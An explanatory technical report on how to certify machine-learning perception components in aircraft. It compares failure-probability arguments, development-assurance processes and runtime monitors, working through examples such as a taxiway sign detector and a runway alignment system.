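Imagine an ODD with only four possible images of a sign: in sunshine (probability 0.70), under cloud (0.20), in rain (0.08) and against a low sun (0.02). If the network always misses the sign against a low sun and always finds it otherwise, its probability of failure is 0.02, or 0.06 at an airport where aircraft face a low sun three times as often. Nothing inside the network is random, so this probability comes entirely from how often each image occurs. The number is well defined, though whether it should be used alongside the failure rate of a power supply is disputed.

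European guidance leans towards asking for a separate failure rate for the learned component. According to *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, the means of compliance that EASA anticipates for machine learning include choosing safety-related metrics and estimating a probability from them. Durand and colleagues likewise interpret EASA's position to be that the estimate is necessary, but not sufficient without further evidence about the model's performance.

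### A warning for No Entry signs

Pai's worked example is an alert for No Entry signs during taxiing. Such a sign may mark a taxiway that aircraft must use in the other direction, or a road that crosses their path. Once the component confirms a sign, a controller passes the alert to the cockpit.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), an earlier study of a similar system, distinguishes three variants by the pilot's role. In the first, the system runs on a pilot's electronic flight bag, and its failures are minor. In the second, it warns the crew or brakes automatically. In the third, the sign data feed a system that steers the aircraft autonomously, and the DAL rises to B or A, depending on the aircraft.

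A taxiing aircraft leaves the network little time. Pai takes from the earlier study a top speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. The aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds at top speed. The component needs its twelve images within that time, so the camera and network would have to deliver about ten a second.

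Loss and malfunction of the alert both count as minor, so each has a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. In their fault tree, Dmitriev and colleagues allow the network's misses to cause a failure on 4 × 10⁻⁴ of flights. They assume that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two No Entry signs, so they halve this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

Pai states this last limit per flight or taxi operation, but the halving makes more sense if the limit applies to each sign. Two signs at 2 × 10⁻⁴ each use up the 4 × 10⁻⁴ available for the flight. Over four hours, that comes to 10⁻⁴ per hour, a tenth of the safety objective. The rest is left for faults in the controller, the cockpit warning system and the hardware.

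### Pai's corrections to the fault tree

Pai kept these numbers but redrew the tree because he believes the earlier study applied the method wrongly. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. Pai points out that an alert can also be missing while every unit is working and available, because the network failed to detect the sign. He therefore classes a missing alert as a malfunction, alongside the false alert, the only malfunction in the earlier hazard assessment.

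The correction doesn't change the numbers in this system, where loss and malfunction have the same severity, but it could matter a great deal in others. Dalla Corte analyses a helicopter guidance display for which losing the guidance is minor and misleading guidance is major. An engineer who classified misleading guidance from that display as loss of function would loosen its limit from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³.

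Pai also extended the boundary of the learned component to include the step that combines the twelve images. The earlier study had called this step tracking and counted it as part of the braking controller. Pai calls it detection confirmation because it only counts detections and does not follow objects from image to image. The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ therefore applies to the confirmed result, which the component passes to the rest of the aircraft.

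His fault tree follows normal practice in leaving out programming errors in the controller and the cockpit warning system. It does include an event for the network's insufficient performance, which he acknowledges departs from convention. He justifies this by arguing that fault-tree arithmetic accepts probabilities as well as hourly failure rates, and that the network has a probability of failure in the sense of the sum above.

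### From 2 in 10,000 to one miss in ten

The component confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. The component therefore fails only when the network misses the sign in seven or more images.

Let p be the per-image miss probability. If the twelve responses are independent and p is the same for each, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of failing to confirm the sign is

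P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are misses. For p = 0.1 and exactly seven misses, there are 792 such ways, each with a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. Their product is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight or more misses add another 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. The limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the total for a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten is only a quarter of the limit.

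| Per-image miss probability | Probability of failing to confirm the sign |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.10 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.124 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.20 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

The component just reaches its limit at a miss probability of about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. The margin is necessary because seven misses have to coincide for the component to fail, so its failure probability grows almost with the seventh power of the miss probability. A network that misses twice as often as the requirement allows makes the component fail nearly 80 times as often.

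The confirmation threshold is also a design choice. Solving the same formula for other thresholds gives a maximum miss probability of about 0.172 if confirming a sign takes five detections, and 0.083 if it takes seven. (Pai reads slightly higher values, 0.177 and 0.087, from a graph.) Lowering the threshold is therefore an easy way to make a mediocre network pass, at least for misses.

Dmitriev and colleagues had used a Poisson distribution to choose a threshold of five and a maximum miss probability of 0.19. Pai finds the justification for these choices weak and notes that Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged the binomial distribution was more precise. A Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well when there are many trials and each event is rare, but here there are only twelve trials and misses are fairly common. The binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for the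 earlier values, twice the effective limit.

The formula allows suspiciously high miss rates even when the target is strict. With the same twelve images and a threshold of six, a limit of 10⁻⁷ would allow a miss probability of about 0.04. A limit of 10⁻⁹ would allow about 0.02, so a network that misses the runway in one image out of 50 would be acceptable for a catastrophic failure condition. These results depend entirely on the assumption that the images are independent, which Pai concedes does not hold.

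### Recall and generalisation error

Developers of image detectors usually report recall, the fraction of objects in the test images that the detector finds, rather than miss probability. A miss probability of at most 0.1 means a recall of at least 0.9, which is an ordinary figure in computer vision. Pai has thus connected a safety objective for an aircraft function to a metric that the network's developers already calculate.

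A hit in his example requires the right label and a correct box around the sign, so the requirement includes how closely the box has to fit. If one tester accepts a loosely drawn box and another does not, they can measure different recalls for the same network.

Pai also proves that, for a model that answers yes or no, the probability of failure equals the generalisation error under zero-one loss. A loss function assigns a penalty to each answer, and the generalisation error is the average penalty on new inputs drawn from the conditions of use. Zero-one loss gives every wrong answer a penalty of 1 and every right answer a penalty of 0. The average penalty is therefore the total probability of the inputs the model gets wrong, which is how Pai defined the probability of failure.

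The result is useful because it links the probabilities of failure that safety engineers work with to generalisation error, which learning theory has methods for bounding. In the sign example, Pai can require a generalisation error of at most 0.124, the value at which the component reaches its limit, and a miss rate of at most 0.1 on the test images. The gap of 0.024 is a margin in case the network does worse in use than in the test.

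The identity holds only when the error is measured over the right set of images. Suppose that one image in 100 from a taxiing aircraft contains a No Entry sign. A network that never reports a sign would miss every one, yet its generalisation error over the whole taxi would be 0.01, well within the limit of 0.124. Pai avoids this problem by restricting his analysis to images that contain a sign, and a developer who borrows the method has to do the same. The identity also does not extend to the smoother loss functions that developers usually use to train networks, so a low training loss is encouraging but is not a probability of failure.

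Pai also limits the proportion of misses among the twelve images to 0.187, which he obtains by adding one standard deviation to the expected number of misses and dividing by twelve. Three misses exceed this proportion. By the binomial formula, a network with a miss probability of exactly 0.1 has three or more misses in about 11 percent of sequences, nearly all of which still end in a confirmed detection. If applied to each sequence, the requirement would reject a network that comfortably meets the safety limit. It is more workable as a limit on the average proportion of misses over many sequences.

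### False alarms

Pai's derivation covers only taxiing past a sign that is present, and it assumes that the scene contains no other sign or object that the network could mistake for one. The requirements therefore do not account for false alarms. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic and suggests a multinomial model, which can handle more than two outcomes per image, as a possible remedy.

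The gap matters because raising the confirmation threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose, for illustration, that the network wrongly sees a sign in 5 percent of images without one, and that these errors are also independent. With a threshold of six, the component would confirm a non-existent sign in about one sequence in 90,000. A ten-minute taxi contains 500 sequences of 1.2 seconds, so the crew would get a false alert on roughly one taxi in 180. Averaged over a four-hour flight, the rate is 1.4 × 10⁻³ per hour, which exceeds the safety objective of 10⁻³.

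At p = 0.1, a threshold of three would cut the probability of failing to confirm a real sign from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 5 × 10⁻⁹. But the crew would get around ten false alerts on every taxi, and would presumably soon ignore them or switch the system off. A developer who had to meet only the requirement on misses would have no reason to reject this design.

Pai also allocates the entire 2 × 10⁻⁴ to misses, although in the corrected fault tree it covers any malfunction of the sign detection, including false confirmations. Giving half of it to false alarms would lower the maximum miss probability only from 0.124 to about 0.111, so a network that met the requirement of 0.1 would still pass. Limiting false alarms is harder, because the component has hundreds of chances to raise one during each taxi and only a couple of chances to miss a sign.

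### Setting requirements without verifying them

Pai uses the binomial model to write requirements but rules it out as evidence that a finished component meets them. A developer cannot measure a recall of 0.9, put it into the formula and present the resulting 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the authority as the component's failure probability.

A network could find the sign in nine images out of ten and still be unsafe if all its misses were of the same tenth of the signs, perhaps those with faded paint. It would meet the recall requirement but miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Testers therefore have to run the complete component on real image sequences and count the signs it fails to confirm.

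Pai defends using a random model to set requirements by arguing that random behaviour lies between always being right and always being wrong. He concludes that any network that testers have shown to meet or exceed the requirements will also meet the safety objective. This is true if the requirements include the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the component, because that limit is the objective. Meeting the recall figure does not guarantee meeting the objective, as the example of the network with the faded signs shows.

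Recall is still useful as a training goal. Developers need a numerical target long before they have a component to test, and post-processing is unlikely to make a network acceptable if it detects signs in only half the images. Dalla Corte notes that an aircraft manufacturer can also ask a supplier for a given level of model performance before integrating the model into the aircraft.

Pai lists other gaps in the method as future work. It does not yet treat a network's response to distorted or abnormal images separately, although he proposes to count the resulting errors as part of the generalisation error. It also applies only to yes-or-no answers, but a runway detector that guides an aircraft has to report a position.

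### Position errors and the exceedance rate

A reported position is almost never exactly right, so a developer cannot just count wrong answers. The usual metrics average the size of the error instead, which can hide rare but dangerous errors. For example, two hypothetical runway detectors could both have a mean error of 2 metres. One is always 2 metres off, while the other is 1 metre off in 99 images out of 100 and 101 metres off in the last. Only the second makes an error large enough to guide an aircraft off the runway.

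*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, illustrates the difficulty. It examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown, using a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading relative to it. In simulator images, the average squared error of the two outputs combined was 15.7 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions. The network is clearly worse at night, but these averages mix distance with angle, and nobody could work out from them how often the estimate would be bad enough to steer the aircraft off the runway, a condition that Paul and colleagues class as catastrophic.

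Dalla Corte proposes the exceedance rate as a metric for such outputs. Engineers choose a safety threshold τ, count the test samples whose error is larger than τ, and divide by the number of samples:

ExR(τ) = (number of samples with |error| > τ) / (number of samples)

With a threshold of 20 metres, the first invented detector has an exceedance rate of 0 and the second a rate of 1 percent. The threshold classifies each position as acceptable or not, so the rate estimates the probability of failure in Pai's sense. According to Dalla Corte, this holds only if the test data represent the ODD and include accurate true values, the relationship between inputs and correct outputs does not change over time, and an error above the threshold is actually a failure.

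The last condition makes the choice of threshold very important. Dalla Corte would take it from regulations where they exist, or otherwise from a comparable conventional system. If neither is available, engineers could derive it from the largest deviation the aircraft can tolerate. If the tolerable deviation is 30 metres and the rest of the system can double an error in the network's output, the threshold is at most 15 metres.

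Dalla Corte's own example shows how the threshold can be set too loosely. The helicopter display uses a network to predict how latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds, and it shows the pilot a correction towards the runway's centre line. He derives the threshold from a navigation standard for the approach, which allows an error of 0.3 nautical miles, and arrives at about 0.2 nautical miles, or 370 metres. At 140 knots a helicopter travels about 720 metres in ten seconds, so a prediction could be wrong by half that distance without counting as an exceedance. The standard may be right for navigating towards an airport, but an error of 300 metres is several times the width of a runway. An exceedance rate of zero at this threshold would be little evidence that the guidance lines the aircraft up with the runway.

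Because the exceedance rate is an average over all samples, Dalla Corte also requires engineers to divide the test data into groups, such as combinations of light and visibility, and to check the worst ones separately. In his example, the rate is 0.3 percent by day in good visibility and 4.8 percent at night with visibility below one kilometre. The overall rate, weighted by the number of samples, is about 0.8 percent, a sixth of the rate in the worst group. If a group exceeds its limit, the developer has to improve the model or remove those conditions from the ODD.

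The proposed limits depend on severity. In the table, ε is a margin for the difference between the model's performance on test data and in use.

| Worst effect of a misleading output | Limit over all samples | Limit in the worst groups |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% − ε | 15% |
| Major | 5% − ε | 7.5% |
| Hazardous | 3% − ε | 4.5% |
| Catastrophic | 1% − ε | 1.5% |

Dalla Corte includes the last two rows for future guidance, because he reads EASA's current concept paper as excluding learned components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

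Dalla Corte chose these limits as ambitious but achievable with current models, not as shares of a safety objective, and expects monitors, fallback functions and human oversight to provide the remaining safety. The limits for minor and catastrophic outputs differ by a factor of ten, whereas the corresponding safety objectives for a large aeroplane differ by a factor of a million. In the helicopter example, misleading guidance is a major condition. The hardware may cause it with a probability of at most 10⁻⁵, while the network may exceed the threshold in nearly 5 percent of its outputs.

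To connect the two figures, engineers have to decide what pattern of bad outputs counts as a failure. Dalla Corte sketches the calculation for a single exceedance, for several in a row, and for a certain number within a time window, which again uses the binomial formula. A network that produces five outputs a second produces 18,000 an hour. At an exceedance rate of 5 percent, at least one bad output is practically certain every hour, so a system that one bad output can mislead cannot meet the objective.

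The calculated failure probability is much lower if the system fails only after seven bad outputs in a row, or 1.4 seconds of misleading guidance. Dalla Corte's formula divides the hour into blocks of seven outputs and gives a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶. That is too low, because a run can start at any output and straddle two blocks. Counting every starting point gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, slightly above the nominal 10⁻⁵ for a major condition. Both figures assume that a bad output does not make the next one more likely to be bad. Dalla Corte considers this a strong assumption, so he leaves the conversion out of his proposed process and offers it only as a direction for later work.

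## The case for relying on development rigour instead of a failure rate

Engineers assign no failure rate to conventional aircraft software in the safety assessment, even where a software error could destroy the aircraft. Some specialists would treat learned components the same way. The developer would follow a demanding process and verify the component against its requirements, and engineers would leave its mistakes out of the fault tree.

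This practice is based on DO-178C, the standard that the FAA and EASA accept for airborne software. The DAL determines how many of the standard's objectives developers must meet, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A, and how independent the checks on their work must be.

The main argument for this approach is that software errors are systematic. Suppose the display software draws the runway on the wrong side whenever the aircraft's heading passes through north. Once engineers know about the error, they can remove it, so they have little use for knowing that it appears on one approach in 50,000. Until then, they can't estimate how often it appears, and testing can't measure very low rates. Any failure rate given for the software would be a guess, but in the fault tree it would look as reliable as the rate for a power supply.

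Assigning failure rates to software would also encourage engineers to multiply them as if the failures were independent. If two programs each had a guessed rate of 10⁻⁵, an engineer could multiply the rates to get 10⁻¹⁰ and conclude that the design met the target for a catastrophic failure condition, even though both programmers might have misread the same ambiguous requirement. Without the rates, the engineer has to argue directly that the two programs won't fail together.

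The tradition also has a good record, since the aircraft that the FAA regards as acceptably safe in service fly with software that has no assigned failure rate.

### Finding functions that nobody specified

Developers following DO-178C guard against unintended functions by starting from written requirements. They refine these into more detailed requirements, write code to satisfy them, and record the links at each step. A reviewer can then trace any requirement to the code that implements it, or any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

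Testers derive their tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests execute, known as structural coverage. Suppose a programmer left in a test aid that shifts the runway position by 50 metres for a certain airport code. No requirement covers the shift, so no test triggers it, and the coverage measurement shows lines that never ran. The developers must then find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

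The measurement is stricter at higher levels. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if the software shows guidance only when the position is fresh and the camera is healthy, level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the position stale, and one with only the camera unhealthy.

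For certification, engineers also check how the software responds to equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. This process doesn't prove that the requirements are right, but it makes it hard for a function outside them to go unnoticed.

### Why this breaks down for trained weights

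The program that runs a neural network is short and ordinary. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and passes them to the next layer, and developers can trace and test it under DO-178C like any other code. But the weights determine what the network recognises, and the program would be the same whether that was runways or something else.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 paper from two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why the usual safeguards are less effective for neural networks. Developers cannot trace weights to requirements, and they learn almost nothing from structural coverage. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage.

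The problem arises even in the tiny runway-alignment network studied by Paul and colleagues, which has 2,256 weights and passes 128 pixel values through layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons to two outputs. If each of the 32 neurons in those layers counts as either on or off, there are up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. A tester could record which combinations occur, but no requirement specifies which ones should occur for which images. If a network has learned to judge distance from painted markings, there is no unexecuted line of code to reveal it.

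### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's replacement is learning assurance. Its definition is worded like that of conventional development assurance, but it covers errors in a "data-driven learning process". Developers must identify and correct these errors so that the component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and has sufficient generalisation and robustness.

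Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the detailed design, then up the right side through integration and testing, checking each stage against the one opposite. Machine learning adds a second V for data and training, making the diagram a W.

For a runway detector, the work would begin with requirements for what it must detect, how well, and in which ODD. The developers then set requirements for the data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labelling, and verify that the images meet them. They split the images into training, tuning and test sets. After training the model, they check it against its requirements on the test set. At this point, the middle peak of the W, they have a verified model, but it is still on a training computer.

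In the second descent, developers prepare the model to run on the aircraft. They may have to convert it to a different programming language or store its weights with fewer digits to fit the onboard computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA requires applicants to document such changes and show that they don't degrade the model. In Pai's taxiing example, a conversion that raised the per-image miss probability from 0.10 to 0.13 would put the component over its limit of 0.124. The final checks therefore have to cover the model as it runs in the integrated system.

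Traceability is still possible, but in a different form. The developers record how they produced each version of the model, from the raw images through the training runs to the delivered file. If the detector gives a wrong position at an airport with moved markings, an engineer can search the records and discover that the training data contained no such airport. The records help engineers find the cause of an error that someone has noticed. They are a weaker safeguard than the link from code to requirement, which can expose a hidden function before it causes an error.

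EASA also asks for explainability, which for developers may include heatmaps of the parts of an image that most affected the output. A heatmap could show that the distance estimate depends on the markings, if someone examined the right images. Where full insight into the model is not possible, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

### The numbers in EASA's guidance

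EASA's guidance still requires quantitative evidence under learning assurance. Its objectives for learned models, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them, require applicants to choose suitable performance metrics and validate the model against them on independent data that reflect operating conditions. Objective LM-04 also calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which applicants usually have to provide by combining extensive tests with theoretical analysis.

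A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model may perform in use than in the test. One of the simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to a test set that the developers have not used for training or for choosing the model:

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent test images and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Pai allows a measured miss rate of 0.1 and a true miss rate of 0.124. To support this gap of 0.024 with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 2,600 independent images, drawn in the proportions found in the ODD. The gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so this method is of no use for demonstrating 10⁻⁷.

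The bound applies to the model, so the applicant still has to relate it to the aircraft. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for a clear link between the evidence and the safety assessment but doesn't prescribe how to convert one into the other.

The committee drafting the industry standard already disagreed about whether the link should be a failure rate. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Pai (2023) reported that members were split in the same way as in the old argument over conventional software. He noted that EASA accepted failure modes and failure rates for learned models in the draft of Issue 2 of its concept paper, and he thought this contradicted EASA's position that software has neither. Dalla Corte later read EASA's guidance the same way.

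EASA has so far limited the consequences of this disagreement by restricting where learned components may be used. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will initially accept only components at DAL C or below, trained offline on labelled examples. Applicants also cannot get a lower level for the learned part by arguing that it is only a small part of a larger system.

### The rules as of autumn 2026

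None of the European guidance is settled law. EASA published Issue 2 of the concept paper in March 2024 to show applicants what it was likely to expect. Issue 2 covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA describes the objectives as usable but neither definitive nor detailed. But it can apply them to an individual project through a certification review item.

On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August and called it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. In its September conference paper, EASA still called the document a proposed issue.

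The concept papers prepare for formal rules. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to the comments in September. A second proposal is meant to adapt the requirements to individual areas of aviation.

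The industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is late. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee to write it in 2019. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gave a target publication date of June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

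The first edition will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in service, up to DAL C. Applicants must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and if it leads to level A or B they cannot use the standard. Committee members, who include representatives of the authorities, have not agreed on guidance for those levels.

The presentation treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It attributes random failure only to the supporting hardware, such as sensors and processors. Yet the same slide equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A model can therefore be "correct" and still make mistakes, as long as they are few enough to meet a set threshold.

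### An argument from three properties

The Overarching Properties take a different route to the same goal. They specify what a developer must show about the finished product, without prescribing a process. The FAA and NASA are considering them as an alternative for software that existing standards can't cover. There are three properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want.
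- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity serves the same purpose as traceability and structural coverage in DO-178C. It is the hardest of the three properties to show for a neural network, because developers cannot identify which parts of the network the requirements don't call for.

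Paul and colleagues tried the method on their hypothetical runway-alignment system. The FAA sponsored their work but has not adopted it as policy. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate network through a filter meant to block images unlike the training data. The flight management system combines the three networks' estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. The researchers assume DAL A, which is two levels more critical than EASA would currently accept. The network is a research model trained on simulator images of a single runway, with each image shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels.

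For each property, they set out premises that the developer has to support with evidence. For Intent, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, and the development data must suit the operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples. Correctness places conditions on the training process and on verification, which must use a separate set of qualification data because developers who have seen those data could produce a model that does well only on them. For Innocuity, engineers must identify every potential failure condition of the component and mitigate each one through requirements on the component or on the equipment that receives its output.

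Their hazard assessment includes two failure conditions specific to the network. In one, the network gives wrong corrections because of ordinary disturbances that were missing from its training data, such as noise, tilt or stretching. In the other, the inputs change, for example after a sensor update, so the filter blocks them and the network gives no output, leaving the aircraft without guidance.

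They regard a wrong output on a normal image as acceptable behaviour for a learned model, since no such model is right every time, but the error can still steer an aircraft off the runway. They therefore count any model behaviour that can lead to a higher-level failure condition as a failure condition of the model. The safety assessment can then cover wrong outputs from a component in which nothing has broken.

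The remedies are less convincing. To deal with disturbances, Paul and colleagues require the training data to include all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output, but a model trained on all of them could still perform badly. They leave the quality of this requirement outside the scope of their study. To deal with wrong answers to normal images, they require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If faded paint misleads two of the networks in the same way, those two agree and the condition is not met.

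The Innocuity argument also depends on a complete list of failure conditions. If engineers have identified and mitigated every one, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is hard to prove complete for real-world systems. The method therefore makes the claim about hidden functions explicit and open to challenge, but it doesn't give engineers a new way to find those functions.

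### How much error may remain

Critics of relying on rigour alone object that it leaves open how much error is acceptable. In conventional software, the implied amount is close to none, because developers fix the errors they find or document and justify those that remain. A trained model has known errors from the start, because its developers count them on the test set. Even after every learning assurance activity is complete, someone has to decide how many of these errors are acceptable.

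Work on evidence often does not settle this decision. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), lists the evidence an applicant should provide about requirements, data, performance and verification, but expressly leaves open how much is sufficient for a component of a given criticality. The sample requirements in the runway-alignment study have a similar gap. One requires the network to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway's centre line but gives no tolerance, so a network that was always ten degrees off could arguably comply. Paul and colleagues list as an open question how to quantify failure probabilities for learned models the way engineers do for conventional sensors.

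The good service record of conventional software doesn't supply the missing evidence either, because developers achieved it partly through traceability and structural coverage, which don't work for trained weights. Learning assurance has no comparable record yet.

Defenders of rigour reply that a number is worth little unless a sound process produced it. Suppose a team trains 100 models, each with a true recall of 0.90, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If the models' errors are unrelated, chance alone will give the best one a measured recall of about 0.92. The team selects that model and reports 0.92 in good faith. Or suppose the team films 50 approaches at ten images a second and divides the images at random between training and testing. Nearly every test image will then have been taken a tenth of a second before or after a training image, so the result is weak evidence of how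 the model will perform at an airport it was not trained on. Neither mistake can be detected from the reported recall alone, but rules on keeping data separate prevent both.

Both arguments are sound, and regulators have largely accepted both. EASA combines its process with performance metrics and generalisation bounds. The FAA has criticised the draft standard for focusing on the development process at the expense of the deployed product. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has told industry in meetings that applicants should set requirements for characteristics including the model's precision, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Applicants must then show that the deployed system meets these requirements.

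An early FAA case followed this pattern. Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally heavy algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes with a small neural network. The company chose this function, which is advisory and has DAL D, for its low risk. Its submission described the network's design, ODD, data and training procedure, and included test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA agreed on a means of compliance and required at least as much assurance for the network as for equivalent conventional software.

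The remaining disagreement is about how to use the number. Under the software view, it is a threshold in the requirements, so a model that meets it counts as correct and its remaining misses don't appear in the fault tree. Pai would include those misses in the fault tree and count them against the safety objective.

Engineers who take the software view still need a basis for their threshold. If they choose 90 percent recall because current networks can reach it, the threshold has no connection to the aircraft's safety. To derive it from the safety objective, they have to work out how often the component may fail and how its misses combine, which is most of the calculation that the software view was meant to avoid.

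## The case for protecting the aircraft with monitors and checks around the component

Specialists who favour monitors apply the safety objective to the aircraft rather than to the component. The objective limits how often the crew or autopilot may follow a wrong runway position, so an error does not count towards the limit if other equipment rejects it in time. A detector that errs on one landing in 1,000 could therefore be used in an aircraft with a far stricter limit, as long as the other equipment rejects almost all of its errors.

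*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, which the standards body ASTM sets out in its practice F3269-21. A safety monitor supervises a complex function that engineers cannot fully assure before it enters service. If the function's outputs cross a preset threshold, a switch hands control to a recovery function. For a runway detector, the recovery function could be conventional radio guidance or a pilot who breaks off the approach.

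The main advantage of a monitor is that it can be much simpler than the network it supervises. Software that compares two positions and raises a flag has written requirements, and developers can trace and test every line under DO-178C. The network can then have a moderate error rate, which testers can check with thousands of landings instead of tens of millions. Developers also don't have to find hidden functions in the network's weights, provided the monitor catches the wrong outputs those functions produce.

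In its guidance, EASA asks for monitoring of the component's inputs and outputs, but even with this monitoring it does not allow a lower DAL for the learned part. Torens and colleagues see a major gap in the ASTM practice, which gives little guidance on how monitors and checks around a component fit into the established process for assigning DALs.

### How much a monitor helps

The benefit of a monitor depends on how often it misses the errors that the component actually makes:

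rate of undetected misleading output = rate of misleading output × P(monitor misses it, given that error)

Suppose a runway detector gives a misleading position on 1 landing in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of these errors. The aircraft then follows a misleading position on 1 landing in 100,000, which would just meet a limit of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure condition.

The monitor's miss rate applies only to landings on which the detector has erred. The detector may err because of fog, low sun or an outdated runway record, and any of these could also disturb the monitor. If shared causes raise the monitor's misses to 1 in 5, the aircraft follows a wrong position on 2 landings in 10,000, which is 20 times the limit, even though neither the detector nor the monitor's hardware has become less reliable.

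A monitor can become much less effective when even a minority of the detector's errors have causes that also make the monitor fail. Suppose 81 percent of the detector's errors have nothing to do with the monitor, and it misses 1 in 100 of them. The other 19 percent happen in fog that blinds both, so the monitor misses them all. Its overall miss rate is then 0.81 × 0.01 + 0.19 × 1, or about 0.2. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the unrelated errors would only reduce this to 0.19. Adding a sensor that works in fog would help more.

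The monitor's miss rate is also harder to measure than the detector's error rate. If the detector makes one error in 1,000 landings, a tester would need around 300,000 landings to collect 300 genuine errors to test the monitor on. Researchers often create artificial errors instead, but a monitor that catches these may do worse on the errors a network makes by itself.

### False rejections

A monitor will sometimes reject a correct output. Suppose the monitor in the example does this on 1 in 100 landings where the detector is correct. In 100,000 landings, it catches 99 of the detector's 100 errors and rejects 999 correct positions, so about ten out of eleven alarms are false. Crews who notice this may start to distrust the alarm.

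Each rejection also takes guidance away, and loss of guidance has its own safety objective. In the hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues, failing to detect the runway is a major condition with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. If losing a correct position to a false alarm has the same effect on the crew, a false rejection rate of 1 in 100 is 100 times the limit. A designer can always catch more errors by making the monitor stricter, but at the risk of rejecting more correct positions.

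How much a false rejection matters depends on what the aircraft can do next. Torens and colleagues consider an air taxi whose camera wrongly reports a person on the landing pad. The aircraft can hover and look again, ask a remote pilot, or fly to another site, so a false report becomes dangerous only once the aircraft has run out of alternatives. An attacker who could provoke such reports at several sites at once might keep aircraft from landing.

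Designers also have to decide whether the component may resume after a rejection. If leaving the permitted conditions once disables it for the rest of the flight, it will often be unavailable. If it can resume immediately, the aircraft may switch repeatedly between the component and its fallback, which could be worse than staying with either.

### Monitoring the operating conditions

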